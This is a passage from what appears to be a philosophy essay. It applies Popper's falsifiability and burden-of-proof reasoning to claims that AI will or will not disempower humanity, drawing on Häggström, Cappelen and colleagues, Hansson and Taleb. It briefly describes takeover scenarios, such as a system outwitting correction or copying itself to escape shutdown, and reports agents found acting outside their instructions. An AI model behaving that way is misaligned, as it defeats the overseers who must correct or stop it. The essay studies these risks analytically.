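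Popper generally answered such objections by saying that he meant his criterion more for theoretical systems than for single sentences. The same theory can be written with many premises or few, and he cared more about what a theory asserted than about how someone had divided it into premises. An existence claim can therefore be metaphysical by itself but scientific as part of a testable theory, as the claim about element 72 was.

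This seems to let in too much. Suppose T is a testable theory and E is the claim about the Devil. Any report that contradicts T also contradicts "T and E", so the combination is testable too. Oseroff interprets Popper as having a second criterion, for individual sentences, which prevents this. To count as empirical, E must help to produce some basic statement b that the rest of the system does not entail:

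T ∧ E entails b, but T alone does not entail b

The claim about the Devil fails this test because adding it to physics yields no new prediction about any particular place and time.

The claim that some AI will disempower humanity can fail in the same way. Suppose researchers have a well-tested account of how training shapes language models, and somebody adds this claim to it. If the account predicts the same test results with or without the claim, its success does not support the claim. But if the account *entailed* the claim, anyone who accepted the account would have to accept the claim too, just as anyone who accepts that every human being dies before 150 has to accept that everyone dies.

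### Judging a theory that nobody can refute

Popper thought that people could also judge existence claims that were not part of any testable theory. Popper gives several examples of claims that no observation could refute:

- There is a pearl ten times larger than the next largest pearl.
- There is a chemical compound that cures cancer without ill effects.
- There is a Latin formula that cures all diseases if somebody pronounces it properly.

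These claims have the same form, but they are not equally believable. A cure for cancer may well exist, even if no one ever finds it. Popper wrote of the Latin formula that "everything we know about diseases tells against its being true".

This is hard to reconcile with his statement that there could be "no empirical grounds" for thinking the claim about the Devil false. If medical knowledge is a reason to reject the formula, knowledge of physics and biology is a reason to reject the claim about the Devil. The two passages agree only if "empirical grounds" means observations that directly contradict a claim and excludes refutation by theory. Popper's positivist friends therefore had a better answer than he allowed, because they could have kept calling the claim empirical and rejected it based on what scientists know about sound and living things.

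Irrefutability is not evidence that a claim is true either. Determinism is the doctrine that the present state of the world fixes its future down to the smallest detail. No observation can refute determinism or its denial, yet one of them must be false. Popper thought determinism was the false one, and he listed four other philosophical doctrines that he considered irrefutable and false.

Popper judged such doctrines by treating each as a proposed solution to a problem. A critic can ask whether it solves the problem, whether it does so better than its rivals, and whether it merely shifts the problem elsewhere. She can also ask whether it is simple and fruitful, and whether it contradicts theories that people need for other purposes. Immanuel Kant, for example, accepted determinism about the physical world because he thought it followed from Newton's theory. Popper was confident that Kant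 would have given it up if somebody had clearly proved that it didn't follow, even though logic would not have forced him to.

### Applying these standards to AI

The claim that some AI will disempower humanity is one answer to the question of what will happen if people build machines more capable than themselves. A rival answer is that people will notice and correct dangerous faults in time. Another is that they will learn to give the machines the right goals before it matters.

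The claim does fairly well on some of Popper's standards. Its defenders argue that correction might fail because a sufficiently capable system could outwit the people attempting it. No accepted scientific theory is known to rule this out. Worries about control have also been fruitful because they give testers something to look for, such as agents that act outside their instructions. AISI has found some agents that do this.

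A person who asserts only that some AI will disempower humanity explains very little, because she leaves out which AI will do it, when and how. If she adds that the AI will take over because training gives it alien drives, she may have shifted the problem, since she then has to explain why training would do that. The rival view that people will correct faults as they appear is more informative, because it implies that particular faults should become rarer from one model to the next, and testers can check whether they do.

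Barnett and his co-authors also criticised Yudkowsky and Soares in the way Popper proposed to criticise Kant. Yudkowsky and Soares support their conclusion by comparing AI training to evolution, and Barnett and his co-authors argued that the two are not much alike. If the comparison fails, Yudkowsky and Soares lose one of their reasons, although an AI might still take over. People can therefore argue productively about the existence claim even though no observation could refute it.

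The claim that an AI *could* disempower humanity is easier to defend but less informative. Popper thought that purely existential statements were usually too weak to explain anything, even when combined with particular facts, and "could" makes the claim weaker still. If a cure for cancer is possible, that is a reason to look for one, but not a basis for predicting when it will arrive. Similarly, the possibility of an AI takeover is a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't establish how likely a takeover is.

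### How atomism became testable

Popper called irrefutability "not a virtue but a vice". He thought that a scientist who could find no way to examine a theory critically was justified in dismissing it but always took a risk by doing so. For example, most rationalists, including Galileo, dismissed as superstition the idea that the moon causes the tides, because astrologers had long believed that the heavens influence events on Earth. Newton reluctantly accepted the idea because his theory of gravitation implied that the moon pulls on the sea.

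Atomism was Popper's main example of an irrefutable theory that later became part of science. The Greek philosophers Leucippus and Democritus held that there is nothing but atoms and the void. Nobody could refute this, at least until Amedeo Avogadro's work on gases in the early nineteenth century, because an atomist could reply to any failed search that atoms were too small to detect. But a discovery could have verified part of the theory, for instance if the first microscopes had revealed molecules.

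Atomism became testable when its supporters committed to an estimate of the size of a molecule, because they could then no longer explain every failure by supposing that molecules were even smaller. Popper thought that even while atomism was untestable, it had influenced science more than many testable theories, because it suggested what kind of explanation to look for. He thought it was very risky of the physicist Ernst Mach to reject it out of hand.

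Someone who expects an AI takeover can explain away any harmless system by saying it is too weak to take over, much as atomists could say that atoms were too small to see. If she committed to a capability level and a deadline, she would give up this reply, as the atomists did when they estimated the size of a molecule.

Atomism is not typical of irrefutable claims. Popper thought that few metaphysical theories had influenced science more than the claim that the philosopher's stone exists. Learned men searched for the stone for almost two thousand years, but nobody now believes in it. So even if fear of an AI takeover leads to excellent research, that does not show that a takeover will happen.

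Popper also used an arithmetic example to show that whether a claim is testable can depend on what people know. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians conjecture that there is no largest pair. No search can refute this, because another pair may always turn up after a long gap. But suppose somebody proved that if there are any twin primes beyond a number x, there is a pair between x and 2x. A finite search could then refute the same conjecture by finding an x with no twin primes between x and 2x, because that would mean there were none beyond x.

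A theory about AI could likewise make the claim that some AI will disempower humanity refutable, if it implied that any takeover would happen by a certain date. But people would first need good independent evidence for the theory, because the absence of a takeover by that date would not itself show that a later one was impossible.

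## Does the asymmetry decide who has to prove what?

A takeover would refute the universal safety claim that "no AI will ever disempower humanity", but nobody alive can verify the claim. Both sides of the argument have used this asymmetry to put the burden of proof on their opponents.

A sceptic may compare the safety claim, that no AI will take over, to "all swans are white". Europeans could reasonably accept that all swans were white until somebody found a black one, so she will accept the safety claim until an AI takes over. Someone who warns about AI replies that people should not take the claim for granted, because nobody can verify it and they would learn that it was false only by losing control of their future.

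The sceptic's lesson is still popular. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses the "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 idea that very intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, under a heading about sixty years without empirical validation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a similar argument by the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that untestable claims are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The reconstruction adds his unstated premise that it is extraordinary to claim AI will destroy humanity. He needs this premise because the form of a claim doesn't show whether it is extraordinary. "Somebody will live to 123" and "somebody will live to 1,000" have the same form, but only the second is extraordinary, since the longest recorded human life is 122 years.

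### Häggström's two hypotheses

Häggström (2017) called the sceptic's way of using Popper "vulgopopperianism". He defined a vulgopopperian as someone who is moderately familiar with Popper and fond of the swan example. When two hypotheses compete, vulgopopperians find some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike, and they take the other for granted until somebody meets that burden. Häggström thought many people who deny climate change argue this way.

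His main example was his dispute with Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi about superintelligence, which he stated as two hypotheses:

- H1: Superintelligence is hard to achieve, and human technology will not attain it by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck.
- H2: Superintelligence is relatively easy to achieve, and human technology can attain it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

He admitted that the wording was vague, but assumed that exactly one of the two was true.

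Häggström says that Lappin and Dubhashi argued at a 2016 seminar as if a superintelligence that people could build were a non-white swan. On his account, they treated H1 as correct until somebody refutes it by building one. Häggström and Bostrom had both offered evidence for H2, including Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware. Häggström complained that his colleagues dismissed this proposal after mentioning only one potential complication.

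He then imagined a second vulgopopperian, "O.V.", who dislikes H1 instead. O.V. argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle that provably nobody can get around. Until Lappin and Dubhashi exhibit this obstacle, in O.V.'s view, everyone must accept H2, and their arguments show only that H1 is logically possible. Häggström thought that both ways of assigning the burden of proof were arbitrary, and that people should treat H1 and H2 symmetrically.

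O.V. can turn the argument round because either hypothesis can begin with "there is" or with "there is no":

| Hypothesis | As "there is" | As "there is no" |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | There is an obstacle that keeps superintelligence out of reach until 2100 | There is no superintelligent design that people can reach by 2100 |
| H2 | There is a superintelligent design that people can reach by 2100 | There is no obstacle that keeps superintelligence out of reach until 2100 |

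Popper could still point out that observation could refute H1 more directly than H2. People could observe a working superintelligence at a particular place and time, whereas a mathematical obstacle isn't something a basic statement can describe. This difference makes H1 easier to test but no more likely to be true.

In the comments under his post, Häggström told a critic that the critic, not he, had a strong opinion about which hypothesis was true. His concern later grew, and in a 2025 lecture he said he had come to regard the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent of the questions that will decide humanity's fate.

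### What Lappin and Dubhashi wrote

In print, Lappin and Dubhashi did more than wait for a counterexample. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, a short article for *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, gave several reasons for doubting that superintelligence was near:

- Computer chips had become faster at an exponential rate, but this did not show that AI would improve at the same rate, and chips would eventually reach physical limits.
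- Almost all recent successes came from training on large amounts of labelled data for narrow tasks such as recognising images.
- No existing program improved itself in the repeating loop that Good had imagined.
- Biologists had mapped essentially every connection in a nematode worm's nervous system and still understood little about how it worked, so a map of the human brain might not enable anyone to reproduce human thought.

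They granted that superintelligence was logically possible, but pointed out that so were many other threats. They argued that people need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the technology before responding to a threat. Scientists had both for climate change and gene editing but neither for superintelligence, while AI was already automating jobs.

This is an argument from evidence, and Häggström's charge does not apply to most of it, but later evidence can weaken it. Since 2017, engineers have trained language models mainly on unlabelled text, and these models handle a wide range of tasks. If the narrowness of earlier systems was a reason to believe H1, the breadth of later ones is a reason to doubt it. Even without this later evidence, Dubhashi and Lappin had little basis for judging the probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future to be "exceedingly small"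 if, as they thought, AI was too immature for a credible assessment of the risk.

### From attainability to disaster

H1 and H2 are about whether people can build a superintelligence, not about what it would do. Every superintelligence might be harmless even if H2 is true. If H1 is true, a disaster could still come after 2100, or from less capable machines. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes a future in which millions of AIs, none more intelligent than people, control much of the economy and many weapons.

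O.V.'s demand for an obstacle does carry over to disaster. If no AI ever disempowers humanity, something must prevent it, and one can ask the sceptic what that will be. Cappelen and colleagues consider four answers, which they call survival stories:

- Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
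- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They write that this approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics", who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising arguments for disaster.

If these four stories cover every way of surviving, a disaster happens only if all four fail. The probability is then

P(disaster) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

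where f₁ is the chance that the first story fails, f₂ the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. If each is 50%, the result is about 6%. To get below 1%, a sceptic who trusts all four stories equally must be a little over 68% confident in each. To get below one in a million, she must be about 97% confident in each. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence. A confidence of 68% does not sound unreasonable, but she has to keep it for each story while assuming that all the earlier ones have failed. If people could not agree on a ban, for example, they might also find it hard to agree on oversight.

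In a commentary on their paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung thinks that neither side bears the burden of proof and that nobody may treat their own view as the default. He adds that the list may omit some ways of surviving. For example, many powerful AIs with goals unlike ours might coexist, each preventing the others from taking control. Each omission makes the estimated probability of disaster too high, so the method gives an upper limit. The traditional method of arguing from premises to a disaster omits some routes to disaster and so gives a lower limit. Dung recommends using both. If the lower limit were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

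*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs three arguments that sceptics have made in the popular press. According to one, people would pass several checkpoints where they could stop a superintelligence before it could threaten humanity, by declining to build it, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. People could stop earlier only if they recognised the danger in time and cooperated, yet no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. Much of this reply describes what a superintelligence might do, so it casts doubt on the checkpoints without showing that they would fail. In any case, the checkpoints argument shows at most that people *could* prevent every disaster,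 whereas the safety claim requires that they always *will*.

Another of the three arguments holds that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, so people should work on those failings instead of on AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a counterexample in which separate researchers each act responsibly but their combined results are dangerous. A defender of the argument can reply that not foreseeing the combination was itself a human failing, but if she always gives this reply, her premise becomes trivially true. Sceptics can therefore protect a claim by stretching the meaning of a word like "failing", just as a defender of the conditional claim can with "aligned".

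Swoboda and colleagues find that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to discount the risk. This does not establish that the risk is large, because the failure of an argument for one side does not prove the other. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of machines rapidly improving themselves rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. If he is right, believers in H2 lose one argument, but believers in H1 still need arguments for it.

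### Which tests has the safety claim passed?

Falsifiability should not decide who bears the burden of proof, because adding a date to a claim can make it falsifiable without anyone learning anything new about AI. The sceptic might argue that the safety claim deserves to be the default because it is the falsifiable one. But "no AI will disempower humanity before 2040" and "some AI will disempower humanity before 2040" are both refutable, so she would lose that advantage as soon as somebody added the date.

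Popper thought that only surviving tests counts in favor of a falsifiable claim. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed assessing a hypothesis by "what tests, what trials, it has withstood" rather than by how probable it is. He called a hypothesis corroborated if it had withstood severe tests, which it would probably have failed if it were false. Having many observations is not enough, and in *Science as Falsification* he gave the example of astrology, which has a "stupendous mass" of evidence from horoscopes and biographies but still falls short of scientific standards.

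In a technical note to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper measured severity by comparing two probabilities. One version is

severity = P(e | h ∧ b) / P(e | b)

where h is the hypothesis, e is the result it predicts, and b is what people already know apart from h. A result that everyone expected anyway scores about 1, and a surprising one scores much more.

Let h be the safety claim and e the fact that humanity still controls its future at the end of this year. Since h entails e, the probability of e given h is 1. But people who know that present systems are too weak to take over expected e anyway, so the probability of e without assuming h is also nearly 1. The severity of the test is the ratio of these two probabilities, so it is nearly 1 as well. The years since the first computers therefore add almost no support for the safety claim, just as a dam holding while its reservoir is almost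 empty is little evidence that it would hold when full.

Suppose a laboratory runs an AI that is able to take over and, given existing knowledge, has an even chance of doing so. If it does not take over, the safety claim has passed a test of severity 2. Passing ten such tests, if they were independent, would give a combined severity of about 1,000. The safety claim could become well corroborated this way, but only by repeatedly putting humanity's future at risk.

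Narrower universal claims, such as "no agent breaks an explicit rule when it can finish its task without doing so", are much easier to test severely. AISI refuted some claims of this kind in 2026. But the safety claim does not entail them, so refuting them did not refute it, and it would have gained no support if they had survived.

The claim that some AI will disempower humanity has not passed any tests in Popper's sense either, because nothing people have observed so far could have refuted it.

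### When both sides say "could"

In the Facebook discussion that prompted Häggström's post, Dubhashi asked whether one had to consider "every possible scenario however crazy" before saying that other things were more pressing. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, offers an answer in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004). He was writing about nanotechnology, whose critics and enthusiasts were both making claims about what it could do.

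Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning of this form:

- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- Therefore nobody should do A.

Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and points it at his head for fun, he should heed a warning that it might be loaded, even if he has no reason to think it is. But people can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action could cause a quarrel that ends in a war, so that possibility is normally no reason to choose one action over another.

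Hansson proposes two checks. The first is to ask whether A could also lead to an opposite effect, B′. The argument fails if B′ is at least as plausible as B and at least as urgent to bring about as B is to prevent. His example is drug-carrying nanodevices, which might have toxic effects that nobody discovers for years. They might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so the possible toxicity is not enough to justify stopping the research.

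For the argument against building advanced AI, B is humanity's lasting loss of control. Better medicine would hardly be important enough to serve as B′, but saving humanity from extinction might be, for instance if an AI found a way to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, they cancel out and give us no reason for or against building the AI. A person who warns about AI therefore has to argue that disempowerment is more plausible than rescue, perhaps by explaining how training produces dangerous goals. Likewise, an enthusiast who says that AI could save humanity has to argue that rescue is more plausible.

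The second check is whether something equally bad is just as plausible without A. Hansson uses it against the argument that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, since any useful new technology might do that. The AI argument does better here, because people can lose control to these machines only if someone builds them. But the result depends on whose action A is. A company may say that if it stops, a rival will build the same AI anyway. If that is true, the possibility of disaster is no reason for this company to stop alone, though it may still be a reason for all of them to stop together.

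### Believing and acting

The visitor in the arms factory should put the pistol down even without believing that it is loaded. Beliefs and precautions require different justifications. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk are disputing the belief or the precaution. They may be confident that the risk is negligible, or they may think that people should ignore it even though it isn't negligible.

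Evidence has to settle the first question. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a related discussion on the forum, includes the premise that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic replies that there are so many possible decades that superintelligence has only a very small chance of arriving in any one of them. That would be a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing about the present decade, but people do know something about it, and the two sides should be arguing about how much that knowledge changes the odds.

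The second question depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. On the usual method of weighing costs against expected benefits, the precaution is worth taking if

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If the loss is a thousand times as bad as the cost of preventing it, a probability above 0.1% is enough to justify prevention. "Some AI will disempower humanity" and "some AI will send an embarrassing email" have the same logical form, but the first justifies expensive precautions at a far lower probability. The cost c includes any benefits people would lose, such as cures a banned AI would have found.

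Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, think that this method fails when an action might cause "ruin", meaning irreversible global harm. They treat such harm as infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They therefore require whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, and they don't accept the absence of harm so far as proof. But if banning AI also carried a tiny chance of ruin, say from a pandemic that an AI would have stopped, allowing it and banning it would both have infinite expected harm, and the calculation could not help anyone choose between them.

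Taleb and colleagues also argue that repeated small risks of ruin add up, so a long series of AI models could be dangerous even if each one added very little risk. Vredenburgh (2025) points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that a regulator who considers one model at a time will find that each brings great benefits and very little added risk, and will approve it, while one who considers the whole series will call for caution. The precautionary principle does not determine which regulator is right, and she doubts that politicians will choose the longer view.

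Another reason to place the burden of proof on AI companies is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows this argument from a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry, written when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to continue its case about nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party that may cause irreversible damage has most of the information about that damage. This reasoning would apply to AI developers whatever the logical form of the claims about their products.

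*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also argues that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand their possible harms, including any threat to human existence. Here the asymmetry matters, because it limits what a regulator can sensibly require. If "fully understand" means proving by observation that a product will never cause a disaster, no developer can comply, and the rule is in effect a permanent ban. A sceptic who accepts only an actual takeover as evidence of danger makes the reverse mistake, since by then no precaution could help. A regulator could instead require evidence that the risk from a particular system, in a particular use and over a stated period, is below a published limit.
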